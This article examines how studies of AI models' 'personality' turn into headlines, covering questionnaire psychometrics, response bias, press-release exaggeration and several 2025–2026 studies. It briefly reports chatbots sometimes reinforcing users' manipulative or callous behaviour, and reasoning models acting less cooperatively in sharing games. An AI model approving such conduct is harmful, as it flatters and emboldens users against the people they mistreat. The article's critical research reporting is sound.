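# Headlines about the personality of AI models and the evidence behind them

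## What a claim about an AI model's personality says, and how it becomes a headline

A claim about an AI model's personality is a statement that a chatbot, or the language model that runs it, has a lasting character, such as being anxious, warm, ruthless or open. Often the claim is that it is more so than a rival. Researchers gather evidence by giving models questionnaires written for people, setting them games and dilemmas, or rating the text they produce. Press offices, newspapers and blogs then report the results to readers, most of whom never read the paper. Judging such a claim requires some knowledge of how research becomes news and of psychometrics, the science of measuring psychological characteristics with tests and checking that the tests work.

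A recent example is *Manipulativ, selbstbezogen, rücksichtslos* (2026), a press release that the Technical University of Applied Sciences Würzburg-Schweinfurt issued on 9 November 2026 through idw, a German science news service. The full headline translates as "Manipulative, self-centred, ruthless: AI without moral guardrails?" A reader who stops there will take the adjectives as a description of AI. To support that description, researchers would need to have seen models manipulate people or treat them ruthlessly. They would need to have seen this under more than one wording of the test, and in enough different models to generalise about AI.

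*The Company You Keep* (Henestrosa, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the study behind the release, tested how chatbots respond to users who show manipulative, narcissistic or callous behaviour. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3-Next each received 192 messages in which an imaginary user recounts something questionable and seeks approval. An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores the output of other models, classed 90.36% of the 768 replies as corrective, 5.08% as ambivalent, 3.78% as reinforcing and 0.78% as refusals. The release's headline wrongly applies the imaginary users' traits to the chatbots, but the text below it is accurate. The line under the headline explains that the study is about reactions to manipulative statements by users, and the opening paragraph reports that chatbots often object, though not always.

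### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model is a program that calculates, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next fragment of a word is. Developers fit it to an enormous body of writing and then train it further to answer in the manner of a helpful assistant. To write a reply, the program picks one fragment, adds it to the text and calculates again. Chance usually enters the picking. If fragment $i$ has a score $z_i$, the probability of choosing it is

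$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$, the temperature, is a setting that whoever runs the model can change. A high temperature spreads the probability over many fragments and a low one piles it onto the favourites. At zero, by convention, the program takes the top-scoring fragment every time. Henestrosa and colleagues used zero to keep chance out of their comparison, and checked that other temperatures left the sorting of replies stable. At the settings of an ordinary chatbot, a single answer is one draw among many that the model could have given.

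The company that offers a chatbot places instructions ahead of the user's first message. This system prompt, which users normally do not see, may tell the model to be brief, be cheerful or play a character. Such wording can affect personality test results a good deal. Researchers from Cambridge and Google DeepMind used carefully designed prompts to move models through nine levels of each trait, according to *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge.

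A claim also concerns a particular model version, meaning the exact model a researcher tested rather than the brand name the public knows. *Chatbots with personality?*, a press release from Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz dated 4 November 2026, lists ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-3.5, which dates from 2022, separately among seven models. A headline about "ChatGPT" could be based on tests of either version, or of a later one that behaves differently from both.

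### What a questionnaire measures

A personality questionnaire is a list of short statements with a fixed scale of answers. It measures traits, which are lasting tendencies that show across situations. Psychologists most often work with the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A typical extraversion item is "I start conversations", which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Agreement indicates more of the trait, so the item is forward-keyed. Agreeing with "I keep in the background" indicates less extraversion, so that item is reverse-keyed, and the scorer subtracts the answer from 6. On a scale with only these two items (real scales have more), somebody who answers 4 to both gets a 4 and a 2, and their extraversion score is the average, 3.

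That respondent's answers also contradict each other, since people who readily start conversations do not usually keep in the background. The respondent may simply be agreeing with every item. Psychologists call this a response bias, meaning a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale, or to pick one labelled option, regardless of the item's content. If all the items had been forward-keyed, the same habit would have produced a score of 4 and looked like sociability. Balanced pairs of items let researchers estimate how much of a score comes from the habit.

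Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, or to which its items agree with one another. The Mainz psychologists put their questions to each of the seven models ten times and found what co-author Sarah Osterholz called "fairly stable personality profiles". A comparison between models would be worthless without this stability, but software can achieve it easily. At temperature zero, a model will repeat its answers almost perfectly, even to a nonsense questionnaire.

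How much the answers mean depends on the test's validity, which is how well it measures what its makers say it measures. Nobody can observe agreeableness directly, so psychometricians check whether a new test's results agree with related tests, observers' ratings and behaviour outside the test. Extraversion scores on one questionnaire, for example, should correlate strongly with extraversion scores on another and less strongly with neuroticism scores.

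Validity is a concern for any instrument, including the Würzburg study's sorting of replies. In one of the study's messages, a user describes telling their parents about a brother's and a sister's money troubles, and asks whether that is natural. GPT-5 began its reply with "Short answer: yes" and then advised on fairer ways of doing it, which the study counts as corrective. Qwen called the behaviour natural, healthy and mature, which counts as reinforcing. On a sample of 55 replies, the LLM judge matched the majority of three human annotators 82.7% of the time, so people and the LLM apply the categories in much the same way. But a user looking for approval might still notice the "yes" and skip the advice. Henestrosa and colleagues list users' interpretations as a topic for later research.

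Comparisons need one property more. Measurement invariance is the condition that a test measures the same thing in the same way in every group compared. Write $X$ for the answer to an item, $\theta$ for the respondent's true level of the trait and $g$ for the group. Invariance then requires

$$P(X = x \mid \theta, g) = P(X = x \mid \theta)$$

Once we know how much of the trait a respondent has, knowing the respondent's group should not help us predict the answer. Suppose two models treat upset users with equal kindness, but the developer of one has trained it to deny having feelings. That model will disagree with "I feel other people's emotions" and score as less agreeable because of its developer's policy.

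Comparing models with people is also a comparison between groups. A subheading in the Mainz release reads "More conscientious, agreeable, and emotionally stable than humans". The sentence beneath it makes a more careful claim, that the models "presented themselves as" more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than 70 human participants. The questionnaire answers are enough to support that claim, but the subheading would need evidence that the items work the same way in a psychology department's volunteers and in Gemini 2.5.

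### Four meanings of "personality"

Part of the confusion comes from the word "personality", which refers to at least four things in this literature. One is self-report, a model's answers to questions about itself. The Mainz psychologists collected self-reports with questionnaires and open-ended questions, then had ten people and six chatbots judge personality traits from the written self-descriptions.

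Another is writing style, which an outsider can observe without asking the model about itself. The Würzburg team ran a classifier of emotional tone over the corrective replies. Llama's replies scored 8.4 times as high on "caring" as Claude's. Of the two models for which the paper discusses the ratio of disapproval to caring, only Claude showed more disapproval. Claude was also the only model that never endorsed the user's behaviour in the 192 cases. A headline writer could get "the coldest chatbot" or "the chatbot with principles" from the same tables, and both would have some support.

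Choices in a task are another kind of evidence. At Carnegie Mellon University, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado had models play games about sharing. In the version that ScienceBlog's *Smarter AI Models May Be Selfish, Worse Team Players* describes, each player starts with 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a pool, which is doubled and split evenly among everyone. In a group of $n$ players where $k$ of the others contribute, keeping yields $100 + 200k/n$ points and contributing yields $200(k+1)/n$. Keeping therefore earns a player $100 - 200/n$ points more, whatever the others do. With four players, that is 50 points. But each player ends up with 200 points if all four contribute, and only 100 if all four keep theirs. A researcher can count how often a model contributes, but "selfish" is an interpretation of that count. Another possible interpretation is that the model treats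 the game as a textbook exercise with a known answer.

Finally, people use "personality" to mean the character a developer intends a model to have. Companies write a description of how the model should come across and train it to match, but the trained model can differ from that description.

A claim about a model's personality can be true in one of these four meanings and false in another. Gregory Serapio-García, a co-first author of the Cambridge work, warns in the release from St John's College, Cambridge that a chatbot can describe itself as very agreeable and then behave aggressively in real tasks under the same prompts. A study of one meaning is weak evidence about the other three until somebody has checked how they are connected.

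### Five steps from evidence to headline

A headline can outrun its evidence in five ways. The findings and headlines in this table are invented.

| Step | Finding | Headline |
|---|---|---|
| From score to trait | A chatbot averages 4.3 out of 5 on ten agreeableness items | "Chatbot has a heart of gold" |
| From one test condition to all | A chatbot prefers quiet evenings in one English questionnaire | "The introvert in your phone" |
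| From model version to brand | Version 3.1 of a model bluffs in a card game | "Never trust this company's AI" |
| From a difference to a ranking | Two models differ by 0.1 points on one openness scale | "The world's most open-minded AI" |
| From output to inner state | A model writes "I dread the off switch" in a diary that a user requested | "AI lives in fear of death" |

"Test condition" here means everything about how the test is given that could change the answers: wording, language, format, assigned role and settings. Most of these steps are justified once someone has tested them. For example, versions of one brand may well behave alike, and testing several is easy enough. The step from output to inner state is harder to justify, because a model trained on human writing can produce the sentence about dread whether or not it feels anything, and more questionnaires would not change that.

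Several of the five steps appear in sober sources. The Mainz subheading turns a score into a trait. The Würzburg release contrasts commercial models with open-source ones, which anyone can download, based on two models of each kind. The two open-source models were not much alike. Llama endorsed the user in between 2.38% and 5.56% of cases, depending on the setting, while Qwen reached 11.90% for messages about the workplace. Much of what the release attributes to open-source models is therefore a finding about Qwen. AIGazine, a site that retells AI news, turned a University of Luxembourg study into a ranking, with Grok "standing out as the most extroverted and humor-driven system". The Würzburg headline fits none of the five steps, because it applies the adjectives to something other than what they originally described.

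### One study, several headlines

The Carnegie Mellon study shows how a claim can change when it is publicized. According to PsyPost, a psychology news site, Li and Shirado wanted to compare models with strong reasoning skills, which work through a problem before they reply, with less deliberative ones. They prepared the paper for a 2025 conference on language processing. On 31 October 2025, SciTechDaily published the university's text for the public, under the university's byline, as *AI Is Learning to Be Selfish, Study Warns* (2025), with a stock picture labelled "Evil Red Robot Artificial Intelligence". The first sentence is about "certain AI models" that "can develop self-seeking behavior". The headline replaces "certain AI models" with "AI" and "can develop" with "is learning", which suggests that the researchers watched a model change.

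Digital Trends went further in *Your friendly neighbourhood AI just got smart and surprisingly selfish*, telling readers that AI grows more selfish the smarter "we make" it. It also reported that the simpler models chose to share about 96% of the time. TribLive, a Pittsburgh-area newspaper, turned the behaviour into a trait in its headline, *CMU researchers find selfish traits in cutting-edge AI*, but it also quoted Shirado, whose own summary was much less dramatic: smarter AI is "not always smarter for all domains". ScienceBlog kept a "may" in its headline and wrote that reasoning models "tend to act less cooperatively in classic social dilemmas", which is close to what the experiment could show.

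So the strength of the wording depends on who writes it, and it doesn't always increase with each retelling. In newspapers, the headline writer is often a sub-editor who has read the article but perhaps not the press release, let alone the paper.

### Where exaggeration enters

Nobody seems to have measured this for stories about AI personality. The nearest work on AI coverage, *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, reviewed 71 news articles about people who came to harm after using chatbots. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of 61 coded reports, and police or medical documents in one. These figures describe the sourcing of individual cases. The evidence on how a paper's claim becomes a headline comes from health news and news in general, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

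The best-known study is *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014). The researchers collected 462 press releases on health research that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011, along with the paper behind each release and 668 news stories that followed. They then coded the strength of the claims in all three. For causal claims they used a seven-point scale, on which "drinking wine is associated with increased cancer rates" ranks below "might increase cancer risk", which ranks below "increases cancer risk". A release or story counted as exaggerated if it made a stronger claim than the paper did.

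| Kind of exaggeration | Releases with it | News with it, after an exaggerated release | News with it, after a sober release | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Cause inferred from correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Humans inferred from animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio compares odds rather than percentages. For causal claims, 81% corresponds to odds of about 4.3 to 1 and 18% to about 0.22 to 1, so the odds ratio is about 20. Of the releases with exaggerated causal claims, 57% got into the news, compared with 50% of those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Sumner and colleagues place most of the responsibility for exaggeration on scientists, who approve most university releases. They acknowledge that the study is correlational. A paper that invites overstatement could mislead the press officer and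 the journalist independently. And because they used the paper as the baseline, they could not detect exaggeration within it.

The group found the same pattern in press releases from journals such as the *Lancet* and *Nature*. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) reports inflated causal claims in 21% of the relevant journal releases, a lower share than in the university releases. The news was inflated in 80% of cases when the release was, against 26% when it wasn't. Only about one release in seven included any caveats, but the news was far more likely to include a caveat when the release had one, and journalists were no less likely to cover the story.

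A later randomised trial found a smaller effect than the correlations had suggested. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) worked with nine British press offices and randomly assigned 312 press releases to receive suggested wording that matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect, both, or neither. They then coded 2,257 news items. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of cases where the team had suggested wording and 52% where it had not, with most of the gain coming from releases that received both treatments. For the articles' main claims, the difference (62% against 60%) could have been due to chance.

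One reason is that the press offices had already become more careful, so the groups ended up with similar releases. The gap was much wider when Adams and colleagues ignored the random assignment and sorted releases by what they contained. News headlines matched the evidence 60% of the time when the release's headline did, and 32% of the time when it did not. This is again a correlation, though a causal link is plausible because journalists read press releases. Carefully worded releases were no less likely to get coverage in either analysis.

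A misleading headline can affect what readers take away from the article under it. *The Effects of Subtle Misinformation in News Headlines* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2014) tested headlines that were accurate about a side issue but misleading about the main one. Pacific Standard's *Poorly Chosen Headlines Can Hurt Your Memory* gives the figures. In the first experiment, 51 students read articles on topics such as a burglary rate that had risen slightly in the recent past but fallen substantially over the long run. Those who saw the headline "Number of Burglaries Going Up" scored 46% on a quiz about the content, compared with 58% for those who saw a headline about the downward trend. In the second, with 47 students, a headline about the culprit made readers think worse of the person in the photograph, even when that person was the victim.

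These samples are small, and the damage was limited. A *New Yorker* passage quoted in StatsChat's *How headlines sometimes matter* (2014) says that readers of factual articles still drew sound inferences, because the mismatch was obvious enough for them to correct. For opinion pieces, Pacific Standard reports no effect on memory.

Some of that correction may fade over time. In separate experiments that PsyPost reported, sensational wording at first made readers less likely to believe a headline. Two weeks later, their belief had risen again, even among those who had read a full article explaining the finding.

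## The "scientifically validated" personality test and the finding that most differences are response bias

In December 2025 St John's College, Cambridge, announced the "first scientifically validated chatbot 'personality test'". Six months later Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, reported that most of the variation between models on tests of this kind is response bias. Both groups used the same 300-item questionnaire but measured different kinds of variation, so most of what each found can be true at once, even though the headlines may seem to contradict each other.

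The Cambridge and Google DeepMind study appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, more than two years after its method became public. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) first tried the method on five models from Google's PaLM family. They later added Llama 2, Mistral, Mixtral and OpenAI models, for a total of 18. The team used two questionnaires that already existed. The main one, the IPIP-NEO, has 60 items for each of the Big Five traits, and the other, the Big Five Inventory, has 44 items in all. The team developed a way to give these questionnaires to a language model and check whether the scores are meaningful.

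### Giving a personality test to a language model

Psychometricians normally check a questionnaire by comparing the answers of many people, but a single model is only one respondent. Serapio-García and colleagues addressed this by having each model play many people. Every prompt contained one of 50 short biographies, such as that of an animal-shelter worker whose favourite food is mushroom ravioli, and told the model to answer to match it. The team combined the biographies with five introductory phrases and five wordings of the answer scale to create 1,250 simulated respondents per model. Each respondent answered 419 items from the two personality questionnaires and 11 other tests of subjects such as mood, aggression, values and creativity, for a total of 523,750 answers per model.

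The researchers gave the models each item separately, so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. For the PaLM models, they took the most probable of the permitted answers. They restricted the other models to producing one of the permitted answers. These methods make the results easy to reproduce, but people do not use chatbots this way, and the researchers acknowledge that free-text answers might be more realistic.

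With 1,250 sets of answers, the team could run the usual checks of reliability and validity. To check reliability, they tested whether scores on the items for one trait rise and fall together across simulated respondents. To check validity, they used correlations, which run from −1 (one score falls as the other rises) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (both rise together). Scores for the same trait on the two questionnaires should correlate strongly (convergent validity), and scores for different traits much less (discriminant validity). The team required an average gap of at least 0.40 between these two kinds of correlation. The scores should also relate to the 11 further tests about as they do in people (criterion validity). For instance, agreeable people tend to score low on aggression, so agreeable simulated respondents should too. The team counted a trait as validly measured only if a model's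 answers passed every check.

### Which models passed

The clearest divide was between base models, trained only to continue text, and instruction-tuned models, trained further to follow requests. In the table, "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and roughly indicates the model's size.

| Model | Correlation between the two questionnaires, same trait | Average gap over correlations with other traits |
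|---|---|---|
| Flan-PaLM 540B | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLMChilla 62B | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | 0.87 | 0.41 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 0.82 | 0.29 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Flan-PaLM 8B | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.28 | 0.09 |
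| Six base models | −0.01 to 0.05 | −0.24 to 0.01 |

The base models failed, as their scores on one questionnaire had almost nothing to do with their scores on the other. Among the instruction-tuned models, larger ones generally did better, but only five of the 18 reached the gap of 0.40, and two more came close. GPT-4o was the only one of the three OpenAI models to reach it.

GPT-3.5 Turbo shows why the gap matters. Its two scores for the same trait, such as extraversion, correlate at 0.84 on average, which looks excellent, but a gap of 0.28 means that scores for *different* traits also correlate at about 0.56 in absolute value. A simulated respondent who scored high on one desirable trait probably scored high on others, so the questionnaire may be measuring general likeability rather than five separate traits.

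The best models did well on criterion validity. In Flan-PaLM 540B, conscientiousness correlated at 0.74 with valuing achievement and 0.73 with valuing conformity, in line with research on people. But all of these checks compare questionnaire answers with other questionnaire answers. A model trained on a lot of text about personality could link "hardworking" to "ambitious" in its answers even if its scores had no bearing on what it does elsewhere. Serapio-García and colleagues recognised this problem and added a test that used another kind of text.

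### Prompts that change the scores

Before that, the team had to find out whether they could change a model's traits on purpose. They assembled 104 adjectives that mark the low and high ends of the Big Five, such as "silent" and "talkative" for extraversion, and combined them with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to get nine levels of each trait. They then put these descriptions into the prompts along with the biographies and gave the models the 300-item questionnaire again.

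In 11 of the 12 models tested, the trait level set in the prompt correlated strongly with the resulting score, at 0.80 or more on average. The size of the change varied much more between models. On a scale from 1 to 5, where the largest possible change is 4 points, Flan-PaLM 540B moved by an average of 3.67 between the lowest and highest levels, and Mistral 7B Instruct by only 0.78. Setting all five traits at once was harder, especially for small models. Flan-PaLM 8B's median agreeableness went from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five.

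The researchers also tested the models outside questionnaires by having four of them write social media posts under the same trait prompts. Software that estimates personality from text then rated the posts. Flan-PaLM 540B's most frequent words included "hate", "depressed" and "stressed" when it was prompted to be extremely neurotic, and "happy" and "relaxing" when it was prompted to be extremely calm. Across the four models and five traits, questionnaire scores correlated with the ratings of the posts at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people.

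The same prompt came before both the questionnaire and the post. If a prompt describes somebody as extremely anxious, the model will tick anxious answers and write anxious posts, so the two will correlate. The prompts also pushed each model to both ends of every trait, while the figure for people reflects the ordinary differences between them. The comparison therefore doesn't show that questionnaires predict a chatbot's behaviour better than a person's. The experiment does show that a prompted character carries over from one task to another, which is useful for anyone designing a chatbot. It doesn't show whether an unprompted model's questionnaire score is related to its unprompted posts.

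### The announcement and the warning

The full headline of Gates Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) adds "and how they can be manipulated". The word "mimic" and the inverted commas around "personality test" are well chosen. The text is less careful in its claim that chatbots' "personality" can be "reliably tested and precisely shaped". Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) repeats that claim without the inverted commas around "personality", which implies that chatbots have personalities. The abstract of *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* claims reliable and valid measurements only for "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations".

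The team tested each combination of a questionnaire, a model version and a set of prompts, and many combinations failed validation. Calling the test itself "validated" wrongly suggests that anyone can now give it to any chatbot and trust the score. The study included no Claude, Gemini or Grok models. Anyone who wants to use the method on a new model has to validate it again, which is feasible because the code and data are public, though amateurs in a hurry may be tempted to skip this step.

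St John's College, Cambridge, also claims in its opening sentence that chatbots adopt human traits "that make them more persuasive". None of the experiments in the preprint measured persuasion. Serapio-García and colleagues raise persuasion there as an ethical concern, based on other people's research on matching a message to its audience.

All three Cambridge pages include Serapio-García's warning about chatbots that call themselves agreeable and then act aggressively. Two also quote him cautioning against "blindly trusting survey instruments" that psychologists developed for people. He was explaining why validation is necessary, so the warning is consistent with the study, but much less so with the impression that the problem is now solved. In the Gates Cambridge text, the warning appears only after several paragraphs.

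### Separating a trait from a bias

Doubts about these tests are at least as old as the Cambridge preprint. In 2023, *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* questioned whether self-assessment tests apply to language models. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2023) found that models agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested whether answers to 693 questions stayed the same after small changes to the prompt. Meyer and colleagues measured how much models' answers contradict each other.

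The researchers treated each model as one respondent in its default state, with no biography. They tested 56 instruction-tuned models. Forty-six were open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten were proprietary: three versions of Claude, three of GPT-5.4, two of Qwen, one Gemini and one Grok. They gave each model the IPIP-NEO one item at a time, in the same wording people see, at temperature zero. For comparison, they used 20,993 people's answers to the same questionnaire.

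Their analysis starts from a simple model of how anybody answers an item:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j(\theta_i - m) + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is respondent $i$'s answer to item $j$, and $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, which is 3 on a scale from 1 to 5. The respondent's level of the trait is $\theta_i$, on the same scale. The keying $k_j$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one, so the trait shifts answers in opposite directions on the two kinds of item. The response bias $b_i$ shifts answers in the same direction on both, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is noise.

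Now let $F$ be a respondent's average answer to the forward-keyed items and $R$ the average answer to the reverse-keyed items, before the scorer flips them. With enough items the noise roughly cancels, which leaves

$$F = \theta + b, \qquad R = 2m - \theta + b$$

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait. The estimates are therefore

$$\hat\theta = m + \tfrac{1}{2}(F - R), \qquad \hat b = \tfrac{1}{2}(F + R) - m$$

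Suppose two invented models, Alder and Birch, take a neuroticism test with a scale from 1 to 5. Alder averages 4 on items like "I worry about things" and also 4 on items like "I keep my cool". Birch averages 4 on the worry items and 2 on the calm ones. For Alder, $\hat\theta = 3 + \frac{1}{2}(4 - 4) = 3$ and $\hat b = \frac{1}{2}(4 + 4) - 3 = 1$. For Birch, $\hat\theta = 3 + \frac{1}{2}(4 - 2) = 4$ and $\hat b = \frac{1}{2}(4 + 2) - 3 = 0$. Birch describes itself as fairly neurotic, while Alder is at the midpoint of the trait and tends to give high numbers. A test with only worry items would give both models a 4, and a journalist could report that they are equally anxious.

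### Models and people answer reversed items differently

The equations also lead to a test that works on a whole group of respondents. If $\sigma_\theta^2$ is the variance of the trait across the group, meaning its average squared distance from the mean, and $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance of the bias, then the covariance of $F$ and $R$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(F, R) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$$

$F$ and $R$ correlate negatively when members of a group differ mainly in the trait, because people who say they worry tend to deny that they keep their cool. The correlation is positive when they differ mainly in response bias. Meyer and colleagues found negative correlations in people and positive ones in models on all five traits.

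| Correlation of $F$ and $R$ | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | +0.73 | +0.64 | +0.81 | +0.61 | +0.68 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

If $\rho$ is this correlation, bias accounts for $(1 + \rho)/2$ of the systematic variation. For neuroticism, that is 84% between models and 9% between people. Across the five traits, it ranges from 81 to 90% between models and from 9 to 16% between people.

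Five of the models gave the same number to every item in the questionnaire, which is the most extreme form of response bias. Without these models, the correlations are still between +0.55 and +0.74, so they alone don't explain the result. Many reverse-keyed items contain the word "not", which language models might misread, but leaving out the reverse-keyed items with negation changed the correlations by less than 0.1.

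The cause of the bias is unknown. Some models lean towards the low end of the answer options, which is hard to explain by the eagerness to please that developers train into chatbots, since a general eagerness to agree would push every model in the same direction. Within a questionnaire, a given model leans in the same direction and by about the same amount across scales, so the bias isn't random.

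Larger open models were slightly less biased than smaller ones, but the relation was not strong enough to rule out chance on any trait. The proprietary models did better. Their bias matched the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, was about twice as large on openness and extraversion, and was between those levels on neuroticism. Their $F$ and $R$ still correlated positively, but more weakly than in the open models. A correlation across ten models is very uncertain, and Meyer and colleagues treat these results as descriptive.

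This restriction matters for headlines because they nearly always name Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. The 81 to 90% figure comes mostly from small open models that few readers have heard of. Half of the open models had 7.5 billion parameters or fewer. Some are different sizes of the same model family, so the count of 56 probably overstates the amount of independent evidence.

### Reliability that comes from bias

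In people, consistent answers to the items of a scale are a sign that the scale measures something. The usual index is Cronbach's α. For $k$ items with an average correlation of $\bar r$ between them, it is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}$$

Ten items that correlate at 0.61 on average give an α of 0.94, which most psychologists would consider excellent. But a habit of giving high numbers also makes items correlate when they are all keyed in the same direction.

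To find out how much this matters, Meyer and colleagues added 24 instruments for measuring willingness to take risks, which 1,507 people had completed in an earlier study. Some are questionnaires and others are tasks, such as choosing between two lotteries. The logic of reversed items works for tasks too. If the risky lottery is option A in some rounds and option B in others, someone who likes risk will switch between the labels, while someone who just tends to pick B will stay with B.

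The five IPIP-NEO scales brought the total to 29 instruments, in which between none and half of the items were reverse-keyed. In models, the share of reverse-keyed items almost perfectly predicted the average correlation between items, which fell as the share rose (−0.95). On instruments with few or no reversed items, items correlated at 0.61 on average and α ranged from 0.85 to 0.96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation was close to zero, and α fell to −0.52 on one task. People's consistency also declined with more reversed items, but much less steeply (−0.41).

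The pattern held under ten test conditions, in which the researchers varied whether the model saw its earlier answers, how they extracted the answers, and the order of the options. It also held for the tasks, so replacing a questionnaire with a game does not solve the problem unless the designer also balances the labels.

### How the choice of items can manufacture a profile

The response model shows what bias does to an ordinary test score. Forward-keyed items contribute $\theta + b$ on average. Reverse-keyed items contribute $\theta - b$ once the scorer has flipped them. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the score is

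$$T = \theta + (1 - 2p)\,b$$

With $\theta = 3$ and $b = 1$, Alder gets different scores depending on how the items are keyed, even though the model and its answering habit stay the same. On a test with only forward-keyed items, $p = 0$ and Alder scores 4, which looks neurotic. On a test with only reverse-keyed items, $p = 1$ and it scores 2, which looks calm. On a balanced test, it scores 3.

The mix of items can also change how models rank. A third invented model, Cedar, has $\theta = 3.5$ and no bias, so it scores 3.5 on any mix. Alder appears more neurotic than Cedar on forward-keyed items, where it scores 4, and less neurotic on reverse-keyed items, where it scores 2. A researcher could choose items to favour one model, but this can also happen unintentionally, because many short scales have few or no reverse-keyed items.

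Meyer and colleagues drew two profiles for each model, one from forward-keyed items and one from reverse-keyed items. Their index of response bias across instruments was 0.09 for the average person, 0.23 for the proprietary models and 0.48 for the open models. This comparison somewhat overstates the gap between people and models, because averaging thousands of people cancels out high and low biases. Still, the two profiles differed substantially even for Claude Opus and GPT-5.4, and they were less stable for risk than for personality.

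The formula also shows that the 81 to 90% is not the share of bias in the models' trait scores. The IPIP-NEO has 33 forward-keyed and 27 reverse-keyed neuroticism items, so $p = 0.45$ and normal scoring removes all but a tenth of the bias. Under the response model, and leaving noise aside, bias would then account for about 5% of the variation in the models' neuroticism *scores*, even though it accounts for 84% of the systematic variation in their raw answers. The remaining differences are in $\theta$, and they are small because the models cluster near the midpoint of every trait. A league table based on the full questionnaire would mostly rank models by these small differences, while a short forward-keyed scale would mostly rank them by bias.

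### How much of the Cambridge study survives

Meyer and colleagues cite the Cambridge paper when they call for re-evaluating the published profiles and reliability figures for language models. But the two studies' central claims hardly conflict. Serapio-García and colleagues varied the prompt while keeping the model the same, to test whether a model can play different characters consistently enough for a questionnaire to detect them. Meyer and colleagues gave different models the same prompt to test whether they differ when nobody has assigned them a character.

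A bias that stays constant within a model cannot produce the Cambridge correlations. It adds the same amount to the answers of all 1,250 simulated respondents, and adding a constant to every score leaves a correlation unchanged. A bias that shifted from prompt to prompt could distort them somewhat, but the reliability figures suggest that it did not dominate. Flan-PaLM 62B had reliabilities in the middle to high 0.90s on the IPIP-NEO. By Meyer and colleagues' own reasoning, bias cannot produce such values on a questionnaire with nearly as many reversed items as forward ones, so the simulated respondents must have differed in the traits. The finding that prompts can shape measured personality therefore stands, at least for the larger instruction-tuned models.

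This validation does not support comparisons between models. The Cambridge checks do not show that a chatbot is more neurotic than another because it scored higher on the test, so they cannot justify a headline saying so. Repeating the test does not help, because a stable bias gives stable results. For example, a consistent tendency to choose high numbers could have contributed to the stable profiles in the Mainz study. How much it contributed depends on how well the questionnaires were balanced.

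The title and abstract of the 2026 paper go too far in the other direction. According to the abstract, the profiles are artifacts of the instrument and "not properties of the models themselves". But a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale throughout a whole questionnaire is a property of the model, even if it isn't neuroticism. Meyer and colleagues are more cautious in their discussion and leave open whether language models have lasting dispositions that a better instrument could detect. Items such as "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong way to look for them. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) raise a similar objection in *Personality Without Persons?*, noting that such inventories now inform claims about AI governance although psychologists developed and validated them for people.

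*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) gives evidence that models differ in more than response bias. Wulff also co-wrote the paper on response bias. In the study, ten open models rated more than 100,000 words five times on qualities such as how exciting, concrete or moral they are. The analysis split the variation in ratings into what all models agree on, each model's general lean, its reactions to particular words, and noise. The reactions to particular words made up 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for whether it seems masculine or feminine. A model's reactions on one quality were also easier to predict from its own reactions on the other 13 than from another model's.

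These differences are a kind of individuality that bias cannot explain, but they are far from showing that a model is "anxious" or "warm". Kriegmair and Wulff do not yet know whether the differences predict how models behave, and questionnaires have a poor record of doing so. In Contreras (2026), *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, scores on even a highly reliable questionnaire written specifically for language models barely tracked human ratings of the models' behaviour.

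## Chatbots questioned as therapy patients

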